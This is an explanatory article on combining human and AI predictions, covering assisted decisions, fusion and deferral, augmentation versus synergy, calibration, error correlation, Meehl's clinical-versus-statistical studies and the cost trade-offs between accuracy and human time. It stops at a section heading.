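# Synergy and automation in human-AI prediction: when a combined decision beats both the human and the model

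## What it means for a human and a model to predict together

Human-AI prediction means using both a person's judgment and a computer model's output to answer one question about one case. Usually the question has only a few possible answers and the correct one becomes known later, such as whether a scan shows cancer, whether a prisoner on parole will commit another crime, or whether a student will do well in the first year of college. Researchers want to know whether the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone, and also whether the model saves work. Accuracy can improve without saving work, as when a hospital's diagnoses become more accurate but its doctors still have as many scans to read.

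For example, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) and a model (here, a program fitted to many past scans with known diagnoses) might both predict whether each scan shows disease. A biopsy or a later examination eventually establishes whether disease was present.

### Five ways to arrange the work

The simplest arrangement is the person alone, in which the radiologist reads every scan without a model. With the model alone, the model's answer is final for every scan, and no radiologist looks at any of them.

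In an assisted decision, the radiologist reads the scan, sees the model's output and makes the final call. Most experiments use this arrangement. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems a person decided after receiving the model's input. The order can vary. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyzed seven clinical studies in which clinicians first gave a diagnosis without help, then saw the AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. This order helps researchers because it records what each clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer.

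In fusion by formula, a fixed rule combines the radiologist's judgment with the model's into a final answer. If the radiologist estimates a 70% chance of disease and the model's estimate is 40%, the rule might average them to 55%. With yes-or-no answers, the rule can report disease if either answer is yes, or only if both are. The "either" rule misses less disease but raises more false alarms, so it suits conditions that are common among the patients, while the "both" rule suits rare ones. An assisted decision is also a kind of fusion, but the radiologist combines the two judgments mentally.

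In deferral, the model decides some scans alone, typically the clear ones, and the radiologist decides the rest. The share that the model decides alone is its coverage. Because only one of them makes the final judgment on any given scan, Campagner and colleagues describe deferral as delegation and distinguish it from arrangements that need both assessments of every case. A hospital can also combine the two approaches by letting the model decide the easy scans and showing the radiologist its output on the others.

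### Automation benefit, augmentation and synergy

Automation benefit is the human work a hospital saves when the model decides some or all cases without a person. Using the model alone saves all the reading, and deferral saves part of it. With assisted decisions or fusion, the radiologist still has to judge every scan.

The other two benefits concern accuracy. Augmentation means that the person does better with the model than alone. Synergy means that the combination does better than either the person or the model alone. Many papers call this complementarity, which *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines as the team's total error being smaller than both the person's error alone and the model's error alone. People can also decide worse with the AI than without it, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*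 (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls impairment.

A model can improve a radiologist's predictions without producing synergy. Suppose that out of 100 scans, the radiologist alone gets 80 right, the model alone gets 88, and the radiologist with the model gets 85. The model has helped the radiologist get five more scans right, which is augmentation. But there is no synergy, because a hospital that used only the model's answers would have got another three right. This can easily happen if the radiologist accepts some of the model's valid corrections and overrules others.

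Something similar happened with real radiologists in one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed. Twelve radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. The radiologists switched to the correct answer in only 46 of the 284 judgments where they had started out wrong and the AI was right.

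The combination is compared with the better of the two, not with their average, because either one could be used alone. The average of 80 and 88 is 84, so a combination that scores 85 would beat the average, but nobody choosing on accuracy would pick it over the option that scores 88. Vaccaro and colleagues say most people assume that a combined system should be better than either part, since otherwise they would just use the best of the two. The comparison covers the whole set of scans, so a team can be less accurate than the model on some scans and still achieve synergy. If the radiologist is more accurate than the model, the team has to beat the radiologist's score.

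This baseline assumes that the model can be used alone. Law, ethics or safety may rule that out, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a useful measure in those settings. Synergy is also relative. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled reader and a bad model can achieve it while performing poorly together, as long as they do better than either would alone. The yes-or-no definition leaves out the size of the gain and the resources the interaction used. A finding of synergy is therefore not enough by itself to justify putting a system into use.

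Showing synergy requires measuring the human alone, the model alone, and the two together, but researchers often take only two of these measurements. Suppose they report that radiologists improved from 80% to 85% with a model's help, but never tested the model alone. The team has achieved synergy if the model would score 70% alone, but not if it would score 88%, and the reported improvement is the same in both cases.

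In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants worked on different tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. The AI raised their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, and at classifying birds from 81% to 90%. The improvement was larger on hotel reviews, at 14 points against nine, but the assisted people were still less accurate than the AI alone. Only the bird task shows synergy, because the assisted people did better there than either the AI or people alone. The table compares these results with those from the knee scans and another of the clinical studies, in which orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays.

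| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 88% | 85% | +5 | −3 | none |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | +1 | −3 | Campagner and colleagues |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | +9 | +9 | Campagner and colleagues |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
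| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 | Vaccaro and colleagues |

Studies usually don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI from 420 papers, and only 171 of those effects included such a test. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but in that small subset the combinations did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. The other 1,784 effects can show augmentation but not synergy, however large they are.

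### Confidence, calibration and shared mistakes

When the radiologist and the model agree, there is normally nothing to decide. The combination gains accuracy on the scans where they disagree, by following whichever one is right. Nobody knows which one that is when the decision is made, but the confidence of each prediction is often the best available clue. Many models output confidence as a number, such as a 90% chance of disease. A radiologist might also give a number, write "probably", or just hesitate.

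That clue is only as reliable as its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If the radiologist claims to be 90% sure on a set of scans and about nine in ten of those diagnoses are correct, the radiologist is well calibrated at that level. If only seven in ten are correct, the radiologist is overconfident. A model can be checked the same way. According to Campagner and colleagues, bad calibration can harm a team in either direction, because people who are too sure of the AI stop correcting it and people who trust it too little stick to their own first answer.

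For a person's confidence to help decide when to overrule the model, it must be well calibrated and also higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A radiologist who is right on 80% of scans and says "80% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but this confidence doesn't help with that decision because it is the same for every scan.

Error correlation is the extent to which the person and the model tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. In the invented example, the radiologist is wrong on 20 scans in 100 and the model on 12. If the model's 12 mistakes all fall among the radiologist's 20, the model is right every time they disagree, so the radiologist can never correct it. If they never make a mistake on the same scan, at least one of them is always right, and someone who always knew which one to trust could get all 100 right. Real pairs fall somewhere between these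 extremes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that, above a critical level of error correlation, no rule based on the two answers and the two confidences can do better than the better party.

Shared evidence makes this harder. Amin and colleagues give the example of a physician who doesn't realize that an AI's recommendation already takes key test results into account, and so counts those results twice.

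### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers compared experts with formulas before modern computers existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois by counting how many of 21 background factors were favorable for each prisoner. Predictions of success based on this count were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also made no prediction for an unknown number of doubtful cases.

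Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" for whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head, and "statistical prediction" for a formula or table that turns past frequencies into a forecast. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that Meehl compared the two under narrow conditions: a short list of possible outcomes, a fixed body of data given to both sides, and a score averaged over many cases. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on which ones a reader accepts. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from this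 result, since nearly all the studies concerned success in training, repeat offending or recovery from psychosis.

Later evidence strengthened the result. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reported on 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were roughly equal in another 64, and the clinician was clearly better in eight. In most of the studies, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked.

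Many practitioners replied that they used both methods, so they didn't have to choose between them. Grove and Meehl thought this was an evasion, because the two methods can disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. The school does have to make one final decision, but it could use another rule to combine the two forecasts first. Grove and Meehl did not object to a formula that takes a skilled clinician's rating as one of its inputs.

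Meehl's book describes an early test of assisted decisions, which found what we would now call augmentation without synergy. A researcher named Melton had 14 counselors predict the grades of 543 college freshmen. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula itself, though the difference was borderline significant. But the poor predictors among them did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table.

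Meehl also gave the best-known example in the clinician's favor. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table's forecast stays at 90% because it has no data on broken legs. A radiologist has the same advantage over a model that is given only the image when she learns that a suspicious shadow is a scar from an old operation.

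Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but he insisted on recording how often they are right, because a person who looks for exceptions will also find some that aren't there. Campagner and colleagues turn this into a condition for synergy. When the AI is more accurate than the person and the final answer never departs from one on which both agree, synergy requires the person to be right more often than wrong in the cases where the final decision follows them against the AI. The radiologists in their knee MRI study did not meet this condition. They kept their own answer against the AI's in 440 cases and were right in 202 of them.

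## Why a combined prediction saves no human work

If a hospital averages a radiologist's estimate with a model's, a radiologist still has to read every scan. The same is true if the radiologist makes the decision with the model's help. In both cases the model's coverage, the share of scans it handles without a human, is zero, however accurate the combined answers are.

Some fusion rules make the radiologist's reading unnecessary on certain scans, but if she skips those scans, the model decides them alone and the hospital has switched from fusion to deferral. For example, if the rule is to report disease whenever either she or the model finds it, her reading can't change the answer on a scan where the model has already found disease.

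### Counting hours and errors

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans to classify and a radiologist needs five minutes for each. The radiologist alone is right on 88% of them, the model alone on 90%, and fusion on 93%. Under deferral, the model decides the 8,000 scans it is most confident about, the radiologist decides the other 2,000, and 92% of the final answers are right.

| Arrangement (invented example) | Coverage | Human hours | Errors | Errors avoided, compared with the model alone | Human hours per error avoided |
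|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0% | 833 | 1,200 | none (200 more) | – |
| Model alone | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Fusion | 0% | 833 | 700 | 300 | 2.8 |
| Deferral | 80% | 167 | 800 | 200 | 0.8 |

Deferral reaches 92% accuracy only if the radiologist does better than the model on the 2,000 scans she reads. For instance, the model might get 1,200 of them right and the radiologist 1,400, which raises the total from 9,000 correct answers to 9,200. Her accuracy on these scans is then 70%, well below her usual 88% but above the model's 60%.

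Fusion and deferral both achieve synergy here. Fusion is more accurate, but it takes much more of the radiologist's time, most of which she spends on scans that the model would usually have got right without her. Going from deferral to fusion takes another 667 hours and avoids another 100 errors, which is 6.7 hours for each additional error avoided, compared with an average of 2.8 hours.

The example leaves out the cost of running the model, which is usually small compared with the cost of a person. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared language models with human reviewers at checking the invoices that law firms send to clients. A human review cost between $4.17 and $4.47 per invoice, and a model's review cost between $0.003 and $0.13. At those prices, adding a model to a human review costs a company at most $0.13 more per invoice, while adding a person to a model's review increases the cost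 more than thirtyfold.

### The break-even rule

Whether the extra accuracy is worth the hours depends on what an error costs. Let *e*<sub>M</sub> be the model's error rate, *e*<sub>F</sub> the error rate of fusion, *C* the cost of one error and *h* the cost of one human judgment. On average, the model alone costs *e*<sub>M</sub> × *C* per case in errors. Fusion costs *e*<sub>F</sub> × *C* in errors plus *h* for the person. Both need the model, so its running cost cancels out. Fusion is therefore cheaper than the model alone only if

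(*e*<sub>M</sub> − *e*<sub>F</sub>) × *C* > *h*.

If the radiologist's time costs $60 an hour, each five-minute reading costs $5. Fusion lowers the error rate by 0.03, so it pays for itself only if an error costs more than $5 ÷ 0.03, or about $167. This is what the 2.8 hours in the table cost at that rate. If fusion is no more accurate than the model alone, the human judgment isn't worth paying for, however much an error costs.

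If the hospital could also use deferral, fusion has to beat both deferral and the model alone. With coverage *k* and error rate *e*<sub>D</sub>, deferral costs *e*<sub>D</sub> × *C* plus (1 − *k*) × *h*, since the person judges only the cases the model doesn't decide. In the example, deferral beats the model alone once an error costs more than $50. Fusion beats deferral only when (*e*<sub>D</sub> − *e*<sub>F</sub>) × *C* is greater than *k* × *h*, which here requires an error to cost more than $400. If an error costs $300, fusion is cheaper than the model alone, but deferral is cheaper still. A missed cancer costs far more than $400, so on these numbers a hospital looking for cancer should choose fusion.

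The rule uses a single cost for all errors. When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, each kind of error needs its own rate and cost. The cost can also vary from case to case. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, describes a field experiment at a US chain selling car parts. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains for products with high margins and those with little sales history.

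*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to an AI model that checked briefs drafted by an AI. The model was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups, or 27 minutes, covered every line and caught every planted error. Because 27 minutes is 4.5% of ten hours, a full check saved time only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In almost every review, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to every line near a stated error rate of 4.5%. At a stated rate of 5%, where a full check saved only slightly more time than it took, the model checked every line in 54% of reviews.

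The time each judgment takes matters as much as the error rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-aid program. One plan combined ordinary reviews with human checks of items that an AI had flagged. Reviewing without the AI's flags cost a median of 8.0 times as much as this plan when each check of a flagged item took two and a half minutes, and 4.2 times as much when each took ten. The simulation changed only the time per check, so the longer checks corrected no more errors.

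### Which tasks to automate and which to assist

So far the example has used one error rate for each arrangement, but some cases are easier than others for both people and models. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) works out the best arrangement for each task by comparing the AI alone, a person alone, and a person who decides after seeing the AI's advice.

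Two habits determine how accurate the assisted person is. Let *r* be the chance that a person who would otherwise be wrong follows correct advice, and *w* the chance that a person who would otherwise be right follows wrong advice. If the AI is right with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the person alone with probability *p*<sub>H</sub>, the assisted person is right with probability

*p*<sub>A</sub> × [*p*<sub>H</sub> + *r*(1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>)] + (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) × *p*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *w*).

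The first part of the formula covers correct advice, which fixes some of the person's mistakes, and the second covers wrong advice, which leads the person to abandon some right answers. The formula assumes that, on a given task, the person's chance of being right is the same whether the AI is right or wrong.

From this, Fügener and colleagues derive two thresholds for the ratio of the AI's odds of being right to the person's odds, where an accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Assistance is more accurate than the person alone when this ratio is above *w*/*r*. The AI alone is more accurate than assistance when the ratio is above (1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*). Assistance is the most accurate choice only when the ratio is between the two thresholds.

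If a person follows correct advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 25% of the time, the thresholds are one third and 3. When the AI is 90% accurate and the person is 88% accurate, the ratio is about 1.2, so the assisted person does better than either alone, with an accuracy of about 94%. If the AI improves to 97%, the ratio rises to 4.4 and the assisted person reaches 96%, so the AI alone does better. If the person follows correct and wrong advice equally often, both thresholds equal 1, and assistance never beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

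Fügener and colleagues call the ability to follow good advice more than bad advice *within-task complementarity*. Greater within-task complementarity widens the range in which assistance is best. Amin and colleagues find a similar range in their model and show that it narrows as the person and the AI share more of the same information.

*Between-task complementarity* means that the person and the AI are good at different tasks. In a version of the model with little of it, the person's accuracy closely follows the AI's. The person is right 82% of the time on a task where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 26% of the time where the AI is right 20% of the time. In a version with more of it, the person's accuracy is 58% on the first task and 44% on the second. The AI is now far ahead on the first task and far behind on the second, so there is more to gain by giving each task entirely to whichever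 is better. Between-task complementarity therefore favors automation, even when accuracy is the only goal.

The case for automation gets stronger if a person released from one task can do something useful on another. Fügener and colleagues tested a benefit equal to 10 percentage points of accuracy per released person. When there was little between-task complementarity, having a person work alone was never worthwhile, because no person beat the AI by more than 10 points. Assistance was worthwhile only if people followed correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. The benefit of releasing a person corresponds to *h* in the break-even rule, because the organization gives it up by keeping someone on the task.

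### A test with 100 images

To test the model, Fügener and colleagues ran simulations on data from an August 2019 experiment. Online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories, such as "Swiss mountain dog". One group of 146 worked alone, and another of 160 saw an AI's recommendation for each image. The AI alone got 77 of the 100 images right.

The AI also produced a certainty score for each image, which the simulation used to predict how well each arrangement would do. According to the fitted lines, a person alone scores about 72% on images where the AI has a 90% chance of being right. With the AI's advice, the person scores 91%, hardly better than the AI alone. Where the AI has a 60% chance, a person scores about 63% alone and 68% with advice. Where the AI has only a 20% chance, advice lowers a person's score from about 50% to 39%, while a group of ten unassisted people scores 78%.

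The simulation then searched for the best use of 100 human judgments, enough for one per image. It gave the 64 easiest images to the AI alone and 16 to one person each, with the AI's advice. The remaining 20 went to several people each, a little over four on average. This saved no human work overall, because the judgments not used on the easy images went to the hard ones. In the general result, the AI automates relatively easy tasks, assists people where the two are about equally good, and leaves relatively hard tasks to people alone.

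The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over having one unassisted person judge each image. "Substitution" is the part of the mixed arrangement's gain that comes from replacing people with the AI, and "assistance" is the part that comes from giving people the AI's advice. The rest comes from moving people to other images.

| Data from Fügener and colleagues | AI alone on every image | Assisted person on every image | Mixed arrangement | Of which substitution | Of which assistance |
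|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 | −0.4 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 | 22.9 | −2.2 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 | 15.2 | −1.1 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 10.6 | 6.1 |
| AI much better than the people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 4.9 |

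In the main analysis, assisting a person on every image gained about three points over the AI alone, which is synergy. The mixed arrangement gained nearly eight points more, almost all of it from substitution. As the theory predicts, substitution contributed far more when between-task complementarity was high, and assistance contributed more when within-task complementarity was high. But when the AI was much better than the people, using it alone on every image did as well as the mixed arrangement and required no human work. The participants were ordinary online workers and the AI was an image classifier from the mid-2010s, so the split of 64, 16 and 20 isn't a guide to how a hospital should divide its scans.

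People don't always improve predictions in cases that are hard for the model. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. Human intervention helped most with long-range forecasts where uncertainty was low. It helped least, and could do harm, with short-range forecasts where uncertainty was high. A manager who sent people the most uncertain forecasts could have made the short-range ones worse.

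### When assistance changes the workload

Sometimes the model speeds up the person's judgments, and fusion then takes fewer hours than the person alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against defendants who never responded. With the assistant, reviewers spent 26% less time on each legal requirement and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The same percentage saving would cut the time for fusion in the invented example from 833 hours to about 617. A person would still judge every scan, and avoiding each error would still take about 2.1 hours, compared with 0.8 under deferral.

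Assistance can also make people slower. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes an experiment by Snyder and colleagues in which participants recommended jokes to customers in a simulated service queue. Some people consult an algorithm carefully, and others accept its suggestion. An algorithm can reduce efficiency if working conditions don't encourage people to adopt it quickly.

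Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, offer a theoretical reason why effort might rise even when the machine's information is accurate. They assume that attention takes effort and that people examine a case only as closely as seems worthwhile. In the basic model, a correct decision is worth 1, and a parameter λ (lambda) sets how much the effort of attention counts against that value. Their formula implies that a person examines a case only if the initial probability of disease is between 1/(1 + *e*<sup>1/λ</sup>) and one minus that number. If λ is 0.5, the range is about 12% to 88%.

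A hurried radiologist might believe that each scan has a 10% chance of showing disease. With λ at 0.5, she doesn't find it worth looking closely and reports every scan as clear. Then a machine gives her accurate but incomplete information, which rules out disease on most scans and raises the chance to 40% on the rest. Those scans are now worth examining closely, so she works harder. Her decisions improve, but they take more of her time. Boyacı and colleagues find that this happens when people have the least attention to spare, such as under time pressure.

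The saving also depends on what the hospital did before. Some breast-screening programs have two people read every scan. At five minutes per reading, 10,000 scans take 1,667 hours of human work, and replacing one of the readers with a model halves this to 833. Coverage is still zero, because a person judges every scan.

### Reasons for keeping a person that have nothing to do with accuracy

A hospital may have to keep a person on every case regardless of the cost, because the law requires it or because patients want someone who can answer for a wrong decision. Unlike a model, a doctor can be sued or lose her license. If a person has to read every scan anyway, fusion in the invented example avoids 500 errors for no extra human time. It takes far more human time only when compared with using the model alone.

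People may also be more willing to act on advice when a person is involved. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* reports a field experiment in which customers received financial advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human adviser. According to the editors of the special issue, the human adviser didn't reduce the quality of the advice, and customers trusted it more and followed it more often, especially for riskier investments. They did so because the advice appealed to them emotionally, not because they thought it was more accurate.

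In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online prediction experiment with 292 participants. Human involvement made people more willing to use an algorithm's recommendation, but the resulting predictions were less accurate.

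## How error correlation limits the gain

In the invented hospital, the radiologist alone is right on 88% of scans, the model alone on 90%, and fusion on 93%. Whether a real pair could do as well depends largely on how correlated their errors are, because combining their answers doesn't remove a mistake they both make.

The limit is easiest to calculate when the prediction is a number. Suppose the radiologist and the model each estimate a tumor's width in millimeters, and a surgeon later removes the tumor and measures it exactly.

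### The best weights for two estimates

Suppose neither the model nor the radiologist is biased, so each one's errors average zero. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the standard deviation of the model's errors, which measures their typical size, and let *s*<sub>2</sub> be the same for the radiologist's errors. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated, close to 1 if they nearly always rise and fall together, and negative if one estimate tends to be too high when the other is too low.

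If a rule gives the model's estimate a weight of *w* and the radiologist's a weight of 1 − *w*, its error is the same weighted mix of their two errors. The variance of that error (the square of its standard deviation) is

*w*²*s*<sub>1</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²*s*<sub>2</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>.

Only the last term depends on the correlation. If *r* and both weights are positive, this term increases the variance, because the two errors usually push the answer in the same direction.

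Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, proposed choosing the weights that make this variance as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

*w* = (*s*<sub>2</sub>² − *r* *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² − 2*r* *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>),

and putting this weight back into the first formula gives the smallest possible variance:

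*s*<sub>1</sub>²*s*<sub>2</sub>²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² − 2*r* *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>).

Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. In theory the best mix is never worse than the better forecast. But forecasters usually have to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations*.

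If the model is more accurate than the radiologist, her weight is positive only when *r* is less than *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub>, the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. If her errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 mm and the model's 1 mm, the limit is about 0.83. At that correlation her weight is zero, so the best mix is the model's estimate alone.

When the correlation is above the limit, the formula gives her a negative weight. With a correlation of 0.95, the weights are 1.875 for the model and −0.875 for her. If the model's estimate is 20 mm and hers is 22 mm, the combined estimate is 18.25 mm. It is lower than both because most of the error is shared and her error is usually larger, so when her estimate is higher than the model's, both are probably too high. The variance falls to 0.88, compared with 1 for the model alone. But if the true correlation is 0.8, the same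 weights produce a variance of 1.47, so a hospital would have to know the correlation very accurately before trying this.

### When a plain average does harm

A plain average gives each estimate a weight of one half. Let *k* be the larger standard deviation divided by the smaller. If the smaller is 1, the variance of the average is (1 + *k*² + 2*rk*)/4. The average therefore beats the better estimate only when

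*k*² + 2*rk* < 3.

If the errors are uncorrelated, the weaker party's standard deviation can be up to 1.73 times the stronger party's. The limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.11 at 0.8. The table shows how correlation affects the tumor estimates, where *k* is 1.2 and the model alone has a variance of 1.

| Error correlation | Radiologist's weight in the best mix | Variance of the best mix | Variance of the plain average |
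|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.762 | 0.790 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.871 | 0.910 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.997 | 1.090 |

At an error correlation of 0.3, the plain average and the best mix both clearly beat the model alone, and the best mix reduces the typical error by 13%. At 0.8, the best mix reduces it by less than 0.002 millimeters, which hardly justifies a radiologist's time, and the plain average is worse than the model alone. Between 0.65 and 0.83, the radiologist's estimate can still improve the prediction, but the plain average gives it too much weight.

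*Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* turns the same condition into a "Two to Six Rule". It defines accuracy as the inverse of the variance, so an algorithm with half the human's variance is twice as accurate. The rule applies when the covariance of the errors (*r* *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>) is between minus one quarter and plus one quarter of the human's variance. In that range, an algorithm twice as accurate as the human can't beat the average of their two predictions, and one more than six times as accurate always does.

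Plain averages are still popular, partly because they often do better in practice than weights estimated from past data, as Wang and colleagues report. But ignoring the correlation when choosing weights, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect, can also do harm. If someone assumes the two tumor estimates have unrelated errors, the best weights seem to be 59% and 41%. If the correlation is actually 0.8, those weights give a variance of 1.05, again worse than the model alone.

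Adding more people or models doesn't get rid of the errors they all share. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, shows that the variance of an average of *N* unbiased forecasts is

(average variance)/*N* + (average covariance) × (*N* − 1)/*N*.

The variance of an average of two forecasts gives equal weight to their variances and their covariance, but with ten forecasts the covariances get 90% of the weight. If ten forecasts each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.82, and adding more forecasts like these would not bring it below 0.8. Käso notes that forecast errors are usually positively correlated, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and data.

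### When nobody knows how accurate the AI is

Sometimes there is no record of past errors from which to set the weights. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments and check how often its predictions agree with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out which predictions are right.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a forecaster can be certain that using an AI's predictions will improve on her own. Such a guarantee covers augmentation (beating the human alone) but not synergy (beating both the human and the AI). If she knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any useful information they added to her own would help. Without that knowledge, she still has a guarantee if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth and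 its errors are unrelated to hers or negatively correlated with them.

If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires

*γ* < *δ* × *v*,

where *γ* is the largest error covariance she considers possible, *δ* is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible, and *v* is the share of the variance in her own predictions that comes from error. The more the errors may overlap, the better the AI has to be or the worse she has to be. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move toward automation, since she can safely rely on the AI mainly where her own predictions are weak. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, their cautious rule beat the person alone only when her errors were larger than the AI's.

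The errors of people and GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, had a correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark but only 0.22 on predictions of effect sizes in 43 social-science survey experiments. Even with that low correlation, the gain on the survey experiments was small. The cautious combination had a mean squared error of 0.00510, compared with 0.00524 for the human forecasts after statistical recalibration. Adding GPT-5's forecasts helped little because they were much less accurate than the recalibrated human ones, with an error of 0.0285.

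### The ceiling on yes-or-no decisions

With yes-or-no answers, a rule that keeps every answer on which the radiologist and the model agree also keeps every mistake they share. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus the share of cases that both get wrong. If their error rates are *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>M</sub>, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* gives this share as

*e*<sub>H</sub>*e*<sub>M</sub> + *r*√[*e*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>H</sub>)*e*<sub>M</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>M</sub>)].

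Here *r* is the correlation between the radiologist being wrong and the model being wrong. The first term is the share of cases both would get wrong if their errors were independent. The radiologist and the model disagree on a share of cases equal to *e*<sub>H</sub> + *e*<sub>M</sub> minus twice the share that both get wrong.

The next table applies these formulas to the invented hospital, where the radiologist is wrong on 12% of scans and the model on 10%. The last two columns show how often a rule must choose the right answer when the radiologist and model disagree.

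| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Highest possible accuracy | Right choices needed to match the model (90%) | Right choices needed to reach 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 19.6% | 98.8% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 4.1% | 13.8% | 95.9% | 57% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 9.9% | 93.9% | 60% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 91.0% | 75% | impossible |

A higher error correlation lowers the highest accuracy a combined decision can reach, and makes even a smaller gain over the model harder to achieve. At a correlation of 0.8, the radiologist and the model disagree on only 4% of scans, and the model is right on three quarters of those. The radiologist should therefore overrule the model on only 1% of all scans, and someone has to identify which scans those are.

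Settling disagreements at random doesn't help. If a coin toss decides each one, the combination is right on 89% of scans, the mean of the two individual accuracies (88% and 90%), however correlated the human's and the model's errors are.

A rule can exceed the ceiling if it sometimes overturns an answer that the human and the model agree on. Suppose 90% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist and a model each find evidence against it in one patient's scan. Each piece of evidence alone lowers the chance of disease from 90% to 55%, so both still answer yes. If the two pieces are independent, together they lower the chance to about 14%, and the right answer is no. But if the radiologist and the model are reacting to the same feature of the scan, the chance remains 55%, and overturning their answer would probably be a mistake.

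### Combining the strength of the evidence

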